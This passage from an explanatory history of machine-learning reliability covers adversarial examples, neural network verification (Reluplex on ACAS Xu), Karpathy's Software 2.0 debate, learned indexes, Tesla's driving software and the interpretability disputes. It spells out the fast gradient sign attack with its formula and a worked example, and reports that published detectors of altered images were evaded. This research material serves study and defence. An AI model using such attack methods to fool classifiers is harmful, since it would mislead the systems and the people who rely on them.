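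### Testing: errors that the test data do not contain

Sculley and colleagues wanted engineers to test each component and the whole system, but thought they also needed to monitor the system while it runs because the world keeps changing. One check compares how often a model predicts something with how often it happens. If a fifth of all mail is junk but the filter suddenly flags half, something has gone wrong. The check is crude, since a model that ignores the message and always gives a 20% chance of junk would pass. They also advised limiting the system's actions, such as how many messages a filter may mark as junk, and alerting a person when it reaches the limit. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* generalizes this advice. It recommends treating the model as an unreliable component that will sometimes be wrong for unknown reasons, and designing the rest of the system so that the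 model's mistakes do no harm.

A good test score is weak evidence of how a network will behave in new situations, partly because many different networks can earn the same score and the test data don't show which of them an engineer has. Breiman had seen this in 2001 with his small networks. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), two Google researchers described the same problem in modern models, which can be surprisingly sensitive to irrelevant details once in use.

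In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy, AlexNet co-creator Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a particular wrong answer. They succeeded with every network they studied, and the changes were usually too small to see. AlexNet classified a slightly altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. An image altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different photographs, so an attacker might not need access to the target network.

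Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation and a much faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can leave the weights alone, make the same calculation for each pixel, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *J* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ *J* contains one number per input, the rate at which the loss rises as that input increases. The attacker uses only the sign of each number to move every input up or down by the same small amount, ε. In the best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one such step, with ε = 0.007, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

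The step works because an image has so many inputs. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, say from 0 for dark to 1 for bright. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. The attacker raises each number by 0.004 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.004 where the weight is negative. That is about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Each change raises the score by only 0.00004, but together they raise it by 6. A score of −3, which corresponds to a probability of 5%, becomes 3, or 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.02. In the three-sign junk filter, even the worst change of 0.004 per input would shift the score by only 0.011.

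A neural network is more complicated than one sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave enough like one for the same thing to happen. Ordinary testing misses the problem because a million more photographs, even with random noise added, would almost never include a change that pushes every pixel in the worst direction.

Hand-written programs also have flaws that only an attacker would find, such as accepting an overlong input that overwrites memory. A programmer who learns of such an input can trace the problem to a faulty line and repair it. Goodfellow and colleagues had to repair their network by training it further with adversarial examples included. On handwritten digits, with alterations large enough to be visible, this cut the network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, compared with roughly 1% on ordinary digits. Other researchers tried to detect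 altered images instead. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, examined ten published detection methods and found ways around all of them. New defenses kept passing their inventors' tests but failing against attackers who knew about them, which gave researchers a reason to look for proofs.

### Proving: a network that advises aircraft

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University cited the discovery of adversarial examples as a reason for their work on proof. In *Reluplex* (2017), they tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

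Engineers used a computer to generate the collision-avoidance system's rules instead of writing them line by line. They modeled how two aircraft might move and had the computer score each piece of advice in a vast number of situations. The resulting lookup table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a problem for the limited computers certified for use in aircraft. Stanford researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would be at the same height. Together the networks needed less than three megabytes.

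Each network was tiny by the standards of image recognition, with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Because these inputs had plain physical meanings, the researchers could write down what the network should do in a way that nobody could for a network that recognized dogs in photographs.

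The difficulty comes from the function that replaces a neuron's negative results with zero. Once engineers know which neurons are at zero, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic, and a standard method, the simplex algorithm, can check whether any input breaks the rule. For example, a network might compute *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), with the rule that *y* must never exceed 1. If both neurons are at zero, *y* is 0. If only the first is active, *x* lies between 0 and 1, and *y* equals *x*. If both are active, *y* is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. The fourth case, with only the second active, is impossible because *x* would have to be both at most 0 and greater than 1. The rule therefore holds for every number *x*.

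With 300 neurons, each either zero or active, the number of cases has 91 digits, so Reluplex puts off splitting them. It first lets each neuron's input and output vary separately, looks for values that would break the rule, and then repairs any neuron whose output does not match its input. It splits a neuron into its zero and active cases only if that neuron keeps needing repair. This let Katz and colleagues handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every instance quickly.

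| Rule | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | about 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
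| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

A counterexample gives engineers an exact situation in which the network breaks the rule. The successful proofs cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds within the stated ranges, which no amount of test flying could. But each proof concerns one piece of advice at a time, and a drone could collide after following several that were each acceptable. De Millo and colleagues' 1979 objection also applies, because somebody had to guess which rules would make the system safe. Finally, Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers, which left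 a small chance of error in the proofs.

The tools have become much faster. Since 2020, researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year. In 2021 its organizers set 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks and allowed 116 seconds for each, and the best tools solved nearly all of them. The program α,β-CROWN won every contest from 2021 to 2025. It calculates upper and lower limits on each neuron's output, passes them from layer to layer on graphics cards, and splits a problem into cases only where the limits are too loose to solve it. The contest has since included an image network with about 138 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet.

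For networks of that size, however, the tools prove much narrower statements than the ACAS Xu rules. They typically prove that changing one photograph by less than a tiny amount will not alter the network's answer. This rules out some adversarial examples near that photograph, but it does not establish that the answer was right or how the network will handle other photographs. Faster tools do not solve this problem, because it comes from the lack of a specification. AI models now also write proofs about programs, but those proofs concern ordinary source code, for which people can state more of what they want.

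## The Software 2.0 essay and the reactions to it, 2017 to 2019

Google's engineers had mostly treated a neural network as one unreliable part of a hand-written system. In November 2017 Andrej Karpathy, who had recently left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, argued in his essay *Software 2.0* that the network was itself the software and would replace much of the code around it. He called neural networks the start of a fundamental shift in how people develop software, and objected to people who saw them as one more tool for machine learning.

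Karpathy named something engineers were already doing. The year before his essay appeared, Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, had described replacing a whole set of subsystems, and the complicated code that connected them, with one learned model, according to High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*. Karpathy has since revised the essay, and some of its best-known lines were not in the version people first argued about.

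### Programming as search

Karpathy imagines a space of all possible programs. Someone who writes code picks out one point in this space, line by line. To make learned software, people instead state a goal, such as matching a set of labeled examples or winning at Go, and write a rough skeleton, the network's architecture, that defines a region of the space. Training then searches that region for a program that meets the goal.

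The junk filter from earlier checks for three signs, which have eight combinations. A rule can flag or pass each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A weighted sum with an offset can express only 104 of them. These include the original hand-written rule, but no choice of weights will flag exactly the messages with an odd number of signs. An engineer who chooses a weighted sum therefore excludes 152 rules before training starts, and training uses the examples to select one of the rest. A large network has far too many possible settings to list, but its weights vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them in small steps.

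In the current text, Karpathy compares training a neural network to compiling a program. The dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into a binary, the finished network. He writes that architectures and training programs are becoming standard, so most of the work will be collecting and cleaning labeled data. Teams will split into "2.0 programmers", who edit the datasets, and a few "1.0 programmers", who maintain the tools.

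He seems to have added this passage later. It is missing from a partial copy that the GitHub user ab2005 (2017) made on December 2, 2017. The blogger dirtysalt, in *Software 2.0*, copied out the early paragraphs in order, with nothing where the comparison now stands. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) quoted it in August 2022. The early version had a prediction instead, which O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) picked out on November 13: many of tomorrow's programmers would not maintain complex code but would gather, clean and label data for neural networks. (In 2025 Karpathy added a "Software 3.0", in which people program a language model in plain English.)

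Training differs from compiling in a way that matters for control. Programmers can ignore machine code because a good compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, as Leroy's team proved CompCert does. A dataset specifies the right answer only for the examples in it. As Breiman's small networks had shown, training on the same data can produce many different programs, and no one can tell from the data alone which is the correct translation.

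### What Karpathy thought programmers would gain

Many of the benefits Karpathy lists concern how a program runs. A typical neural network does little besides multiplying tables of numbers and replacing negative results with zero, so engineers can build specialized chips for it. The network uses the same amount of arithmetic and memory every time, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop or slowly use up the computer's memory, two common faults in hand-written programs. This gives engineers some control over how the program uses the machine, but not over its answers.

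Networks are also easy to resize. Karpathy writes that an engineer can remove half of a network's channels, retrain it, and get one that runs exactly twice as fast and works a bit worse. Halving the channels can reduce the arithmetic by more than half, since a layer that connects 100 units to 100 others needs 10,000 multiplications and one that connects 50 to 50 needs 2,500.

Karpathy listed another benefit: engineers can join two separately trained networks and train them further as one, so that each adapts to the other. Sculley and colleagues had called something close to this a problem. Karpathy imagined a web browser that redesigns the system instructions far beneath it to load pages faster. But programmers had kept such parts separate on purpose, so that they could change one without rechecking the others.

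Karpathy thought the most important benefit was that, in many valuable fields, a neural network is better code than anything a person can write. He discussed the drawbacks more briefly. Large networks work well, but it is very hard to tell how. They can fail in embarrassing ways, or fail silently, for example by picking up biases from their training data. Researchers were also still discovering peculiarities of these networks, such as adversarial examples.

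### A 90% model or a 99% model

Karpathy expected that people in many fields would have to choose between "a 90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't". He gave no evidence for these numbers, or for the assumption that models we understand are less accurate.

Nobody in image recognition, Karpathy's own field, had faced this choice between accuracy and readability. The programs that AlexNet beat in 2012 were less accurate, and engineers could not have explained why those programs chose one breed of spaniel over another either. Breiman's examples are closer to the choice Karpathy described, but his forests still made more than a quarter as many mistakes as the readable methods, while Karpathy's numbers imply a tenth as many. Each example also compares an opaque method with only one readable method, so another readable method might have done better.

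The choice also depends on what people can do with their understanding. If each model handles 10,000 cases, the first makes 1,000 mistakes and the second makes 100. For the first model to do as well as the second, people who understand it would have to catch and correct 900 of its mistakes, which is a lot to expect. The second model is the sensible choice for sorting holiday photographs, where every mistake matters about equally.

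But the second model loses its advantage if its mistakes do ten times as much harm on average, perhaps because nobody notices them for months. Karpathy's warning about silent failures is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Whether programmers had any control to lose

Pete Warden, an engineer at Google, heard the phrase "Software 2.0" from Karpathy over a drink, and held back his own thoughts until Karpathy had published. In *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, Warden (2017) wrote that the phrase captured what he saw every day across hundreds of projects. He predicted that within ten years most software jobs would not involve programming. He was not worried about technical debt, because he saw teams replacing whole stacks of tangled software with a single network, which he compared to consolidating debts into one cheaper loan. He also wrote that nobody understands many large systems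 anyway, "so there's no real loss in debuggability or control".

Engineers can often find a fault in a system that no single person understands, so Warden's conclusion does not follow, though Weizenbaum and Rosenberg would have agreed with him about large systems. At Google Search, engineers could see which signal had put a bad page first and repair it. Warden gave search ranking as an example of the change he described, but Google's search team was still restricting what its network could do.

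The loan comparison holds up better. A team with a single network has no stack of corrections that improving one model could disrupt, but it still has entanglement, because a new training example can shift any of the weights.

Some of Warden's readers objected in the comments. One asked, "Is this Software Engineering surrender?" Another expected debugging to become like medicine, with engineers treating an organ whose workings they don't clearly understand. A third raised a practical problem, which was that there were no examples to train on and nobody would start collecting any until the program was in use.

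In *Data ex machina*, the data scientist Vicki Boykis replied to Karpathy that the best way to understand software is to know how it was written and to have the source code, so that one can change it. She divided building a neural network into six steps, from collecting data to evaluating the result, and thought the computer could take over only network design and training. The other steps needed ordinary code and human judgment. She noted that Karpathy made his own students program gradient descent from scratch so that they would not treat training as magic. She also asked what happens when nobody understands why a network can't tell whether a traffic light is red or green.

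Karpathy's answer would be to collect more labeled pictures of the lights the network gets wrong and retrain it. This can work even if nobody finds the cause, which weakens Boykis's objection. But somebody still has to decide which pictures to collect. If the network fails because of low sun, another thousand pictures taken at noon won't help. Tesla's engineers can already look up every weight in their networks, but to find the cause they also need a way to work out from those weights why the network made the mistake.

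### Replacing a database index

In some of Karpathy's examples, neural networks replaced software that was already partly learned. Speech recognition and translation had relied on statistics for years, and image recognition had used support vector machines. A database index is a better test because it is ordinary code that programmers understand well. Karpathy must have added this example after the essay was first published, since the research appeared only in December 2017.

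An index finds a record without searching the whole table. The usual kind, a B-tree, compares the record's key (an order number, say) with a series of signposts, each of which narrows the range, until only a small group of records is left. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a B-tree in effect predicts a record's position from its key, and that a trained model could do the same:

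*p* = *F*(key) · *N*

Here *N* is the number of records, *F*(key) is the share of them whose keys are no larger than the given key, and *p* is the position. The model only has to learn *F*.

Suppose a shop has a million orders, numbered without gaps from 1,000,001. An order's position is its number minus 1,000,000, so one subtraction replaces the tree. If the shop then deletes 300 orders here and there, the formula may give a position that is too high, but never by more than 300. The program can still find the order by searching from that position down to 300 places below it. Repeatedly halving this range takes at most nine steps, compared with twenty for the whole table.

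Kraska and colleagues got the same certainty for any model. They ran the model on every stored key, recorded its largest error in each direction, and used ordinary code to search between those limits. A bad guess slows the search but never makes it return the wrong record. Few uses of neural networks are this safe, because few have such an exact specification.

The team's first attempt, a small neural network, took at least 80,000 nanoseconds to predict a position, while a B-tree took about 300 to find one. They then divided the work among a hierarchy of very small models, converted these to C++, and reported speeds up to 70% higher than a B-tree's with about a tenth of the memory. They tested only data that did not change, and said they were not arguing for completely replacing traditional indexes. Karpathy repeated the speed and memory figures without either qualification.

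Database researchers replied within weeks. On the blog Database Architects (2017), Thomas Neumann of the Technical University of Munich improved a B-tree by estimating where to start each search. If a key lay a third of the way between two keys in the tree, the search started a third of the way between their positions. On one artificial dataset, his tree took 156 to 171 nanoseconds and the learned indexes took 152 to 178, though the two were run on different hardware. Kraska's team answered in the comments that they had tried this method and found it about half as fast as their best models.

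Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* (2018) examined the team's other claim, that learning could save space in hash tables, which spread records across numbered slots. An older method, cuckoo hashing, gives each key two possible places. It left only 1% of the slots empty, compared with 5% to 20% for the learned version, and nearly halved the access time.

Kraska and Neumann, who had been on opposite sides, later worked together on *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020), which compared well-tuned indexes on four real datasets. The learned indexes offered better combinations of speed and size for unchanging data in memory. Kraska and colleagues had wrongly credited this speed to avoiding yes-or-no branches in the code. The joint team found that learned and conventional indexes both handled branches efficiently, and that the best single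 predictor of speed was how often the processor had to fetch data from slower memory.

Few databases adopted learned indexes at first. About two years after the original paper, Neumann knew of no system that used learned models. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) noted that the closest earlier system was a research prototype, which left open whether learned indexes would make a difference in production. In 2026, researchers were still working on how to fit them into the widely used storage engine RocksDB (*A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*).

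Meanwhile, the models became simpler. Most learned indexes now use a series of straight lines, according to *Sig2Model* (2025). Each line has the form position = *a* · key + *b* and a known maximum error, so it is easy to understand. By giving up the neural network, engineers could replace hand-written index code with learned software they still understood.

### Translation and driving

Google adopted neural networks for translation and kept using them. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* announced in 2016 that Google had switched all of its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to a neural network. The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) described the project as the "gut renovation" of an entire consumer product. The Google engineer Eric Lehman, whom Willison quotes, wrote that deep learning "reset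 the translation game" and more or less wiped out past advantages. A small startup beat Google's new system on benchmarks. Google lost little understanding of how its system worked, since the old one had also learned from statistics.

About two years after Karpathy's essay, O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* found that most companies had taken only small steps toward adopting learned software. It named a shortage of skilled people, suitable uses and data as the biggest obstacles. It also warned that people in medicine and law need explanations that a learned program may not provide.

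Tesla went much further with its driver-assistance software. Version 11 used more than 300,000 lines of C++ to help control the car. Version 12, released in early 2024, replaced that code on city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Fortune (2025) reported that highway driving followed at the end of September. Karpathy had left the company in 2022. Tesla also had a reason for the change independent of his essay, since its customers' cars could supply huge amounts of video.

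InsideEVs described a public drive in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12. The car handled roundabouts, although Musk said no line of code defined a roundabout. At one stop sign it slowed but did not stop. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop.

Tesla had previously dealt with the same fault in hand-written code. In early 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a setting let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Engineers switched the setting off with a software update. A network that has learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers has no such setting, so engineers have to change the examples it learns from.

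Suppose a very simple network learns how fast to pass a stop sign by copying drivers, and is trained to minimize squared error, so it settles on their average speed. Of 1,000 clips, 995 show a driver rolling through at 4 miles per hour and five show a full stop. The network will roll through at 3.98 miles per hour. Adding 2,980 clips of full stops lowers its speed to 1 mile per hour, but no number of extra clips will bring it to zero. To get a full stop, the engineers have to remove every clip of a rolling stop. They still need to know the rule, and they have to apply it to thousands of clips instead of writing it once. Then they have to check that the retrained car hasn't started stopping where it should keep moving.

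Karpathy described the work of preparing training data in a guest lecture, summarized in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019). Lane markings differ around the world, even traffic lights can be ambiguous, and some situations are much rarer in the data than others. He wanted tools that would flag examples with probable labeling mistakes, settle disagreements between labelers and suggest what to label next.

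It is still unclear whether the change made Tesla's cars safer. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the US road safety agency opened an investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. We can't tell from a count of incidents whether the old code would have done better over the same distance. In a fatal crash in Texas in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which is much easier to establish than why a network broke a traffic law.

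### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Karpathy had argued mainly from recent products. In March 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, reached a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that in 70 years of research, general methods that make use of computing power had ultimately worked best, by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a general method with more computing power outperforms the program with built-in knowledge. Sutton did not mention Karpathy's essay, and the two may have agreed because they had watched the same successes.

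Sutton was less troubled by the loss of understanding. He wanted AI agents to make discoveries themselves instead of starting with human ones, because the world is endlessly complex. Designers who follow his advice don't build their own concepts into a program, so they can't expect to find them in the finished version. His evidence was about performance, so it does not show that such programs are safe to rely on.

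Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had not gone away. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because people designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, so in Karpathy's later terms, people were still writing part of the source code.

### Which part of a model is its source code?

If the dataset is source code and the weights are the binary, a company that publishes just the weights has released a program without its source. Open-source licenses give people the right to study and change a program, which they can't easily do with a binary. The GNU General Public License, one of the most widely used, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. The legal dispute over AI models starts from this older definition rather than from Karpathy's essay.

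By this definition, there is a good case for calling the weights source code too. People often adapt a finished network by training it further on a few thousand examples of their own, which requires the weights but not the original data and saves the cost of training from scratch. But without the original data, they can't check whether the network was trained on a particular test, or remove a group of biased examples to see what difference it makes.

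The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a compromise, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. The organization argued that developers often can't legally share their data, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on such data.

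Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected that this eroded the meaning of "open source". The Free Software Foundation said that a machine-learning program is free only if its training data are free too. But Meta found the definition too strict. It called its Llama models open source although it did not publish their training data and restricted how people could use them.

European law requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative does. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has exempted developers of most free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still publish a summary of the training data, but not the data itself or the training code.

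## The dispute over whether a model must be understood to be trusted, 2015 to 2019

A hospital could have every weight of a neural network and still not know whether to rely on it. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers publicly debated whether people need to understand a model before trusting it or whether careful testing is enough. They repeatedly discussed one medical study in which a model learned a rule that was true of its data but could have killed people.

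### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

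The researchers still decided not to use the network on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* in 2015. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, wrote in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) that the project's doctors, when asked, thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A triage system that classed them as low-risk might send them home without it.

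Testing the network on more records would not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care, so rating people with asthma as low-risk improved a model's score.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could reverse it by changing the sign of one weight.

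Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with 14,199 patient records, which date from 1989 according to slides by Caruana (2022). About 11% of the patients had died. This time the researchers used an additive model, which calculates a risk score *s* from 46 facts about each patient:

*s* = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each *f*ⱼ is a curve that converts one fact, such as age, into points that raise or lower the score. Each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. Training sets the shapes of the curves, and the formula used for the junk filter turns the total into a probability. The finished model had 46 curves and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs.

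A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. For a patient aged 86 with a temperature above 41.5 °C, age adds about 0.35 and the fever about 1, which brings the score to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. If the graph for asthma subtracts 0.3, the predicted risk for the same patient with asthma drops to 24%. A doctor who sees the graph can change −0.3 to +0.3, which raises the prediction to 37% without changing any other graph. This avoids the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described, unless someone retrains the model, which can shift the graphs for related facts.

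The graphs also showed patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals had entered normal rates as zero.

Nobody used the neural network to make decisions about patients, and nobody confirmed that it had learned the asthma rule, so the case is evidence of a danger rather than of harm. The rule was also true. Caruana pointed out that an insurer estimating its costs would want a model that counts asthma patients as low-risk, because they will keep receiving the treatment that protects them. The same model is wrong for deciding who gets that treatment.

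### Testing a model like a drug

On December 7, 2017, Caruana took part in a debate at the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, over whether machine learning needs interpretability. He and Patrice Simard, also of Microsoft, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that it does not. The conference's page, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), has no transcript, but a recording exists. A data scientist in the audience recalled in *My NIPS write up* how excited people were to see such celebrities on stage, and thought the debaters were continuing the quarrel between Breiman's two cultures.

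According to viewers' summaries, LeCun compared models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone learned, in the 1970s, how it worked. They could trust it because of how it performed. New drugs go through trials in stages, starting with animals, and investigators stop a trial if too many patients die. LeCun thought people should judge models the same way. Caruana replied with the pneumonia case and argued that people can find some faults only if they can interpret the model. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

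A clinical trial would be a much better test than old records, because patients would receive the care the model recommends. It could still miss the asthma rule. Suppose 1,000 patients follow the model's advice, 50 of them have asthma, and being sent home raises the death rate of those 50 from 8% to 20%, so that about ten die instead of four. If a tenth of all patients normally die, the total of 100 deaths typically varies by nine or ten through chance alone, so six more would not stand out. If the model also saved 20 other patients, the trial would be a success. An investigator could compare patients with and without asthma, but would first have to suspect that asthma mattered. Checking all 46 facts one at a time would turn up other differences due to chance.

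Aspirin's history supports both sides. It had been on sale for more than 80 years when US health officials warned, in the early 1980s, that it might contribute to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. As Caruana would expect, decades of use had not exposed the danger. But researchers found it by comparing children with and without the illness. By then they had known for about ten years how aspirin relieves pain, and that knowledge had not led them to the danger.

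The comparison with drugs is weaker after the trial ends. Patients buy the same aspirin that investigators tested, but engineers often retrain a model and hospitals change how they treat people, so an old trial may provide little evidence about the current version.

Both men kept to their positions. In slides from August 2017, Caruana (2017) described a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and said it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. In December 2023, LeCun said that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is", according to Cassan in *AI in Healthcare*. The cardiologist Eric Topol, speaking at the same event, also ranked accuracy and benefit to patients above explanation. But he deplored the lack of solid evidence for many of the AI programs that US regulators had cleared, which lacked the trials LeCun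 recommended as well as the human understanding Caruana wanted.

### Whether people can explain themselves

Two other researchers doubted that explanations are worth demanding, because people are bad at giving them. Peter Norvig of Google told an audience in Sydney in June 2017 that, according to cognitive psychologists, people often decide first and make up an explanation when asked. He said engineers could train a second model to explain the first one's decisions, but its explanations might be no better than people's. A bank might blame a lack of collateral for turning down a loan when the real reason was the applicant's skin color. Norvig thought looking at many decisions together was a better way to find such bias.

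Geoffrey Hinton told Wired in December 2018 that it would be a complete disaster if regulators insisted on explanations from AI systems. People can't explain how they do most things, he said, and a network's knowledge is spread over perhaps a billion numbers. He wanted regulators to test by experiment whether a system is biased, or kills fewer people than a human would. In February 2020, he asked on Twitter whether people would want to outlaw an AI surgeon that can't explain itself but cures 90% of patients, if a human surgeon cures 80%.

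The AI surgeon would cure ten more patients in every 100, so Hinton's choice is easy if the 90% cure rate is reliable. The pneumonia network also had excellent figures, but they came from patients whose doctors had not been acting on its advice. Norvig's method requires someone to choose which groups to compare, so it works better for race, which people already worry about, than for a history of chest pain.

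Norvig and Hinton were also objecting to explanations produced after a decision, which may have little to do with what caused it. Caruana had instead proposed additive models, whose graphs are the calculation itself and so can't differ from it.

### "Alchemy" and the lack of theory

Earlier in the week of the NIPS debate, Ali Rahimi of Google started a separate dispute. He and Ben Recht had won the conference's test-of-time award, and Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries, including ways to work metal and glass, but their theories were wrong. He argued that machine-learning researchers likewise had methods that worked but could not explain why. Rahimi did not want to live in a society that ran its healthcare and public debate on such methods, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*.

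The next day, LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He added that theorists prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only once they have become useful.

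LeCun also gave a personal reason for his alarm. He wrote that the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, because no one could prove that training would settle on a good solution. They preferred methods with proofs, which he compared to looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else. His history leaves out the shortage of data and computing power.

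*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post by a theorist, agreed with LeCun about practical goals but argued that people who want to understand unfamiliar ground can sensibly start with the part they can see and work outward.

Rahimi soon explained that he was asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. Most people the doctoral student David Abel spoke to at the conference agreed with Rahimi, according to KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017). Abel understood the speech as a call for rigor more than for theory. He also described a talk in which Joelle Pineau compared two methods of training by reward. On the same task, either method could beat the other by a statistically significant margin, depending on the random numbers at the start. Relying on testing, as LeCun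 wanted to, therefore requires tests whose results don't depend on those numbers.

Having a theory of training is different from understanding a particular model, though Synced treated the dispute as one about black boxes. Statisticians have a thorough theory of logistic regression, yet a logistic regression model still learned the asthma rule. The theory explains how the method finds the weights that best fit the records, but not whether the records suit the purpose. Caruana's team found the rule by looking at what the model had learned, which required no theory of neural networks.

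### What people mean by "interpretable"

Many researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton first complained about this in a 2015 KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, where he questioned whether neural networks are black boxes in any way that logistic regression is not. He expanded the post into a workshop paper in 2016 and a magazine article, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018).

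Lipton thought people ask for interpretability when a model's score leaves out something they care about, such as whether the model will work in new conditions, whether it is fair, or what causes what. Some want to trust the model, but he found "trust" as vague as "interpretability". If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough. But trust may also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose little by handing decisions to a model that fails only where they would, but they have a reason to keep watching one that fails on cases they find easy. A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis still knows that asthma is dangerous, so this distinction partly answers Hinton and Norvig.

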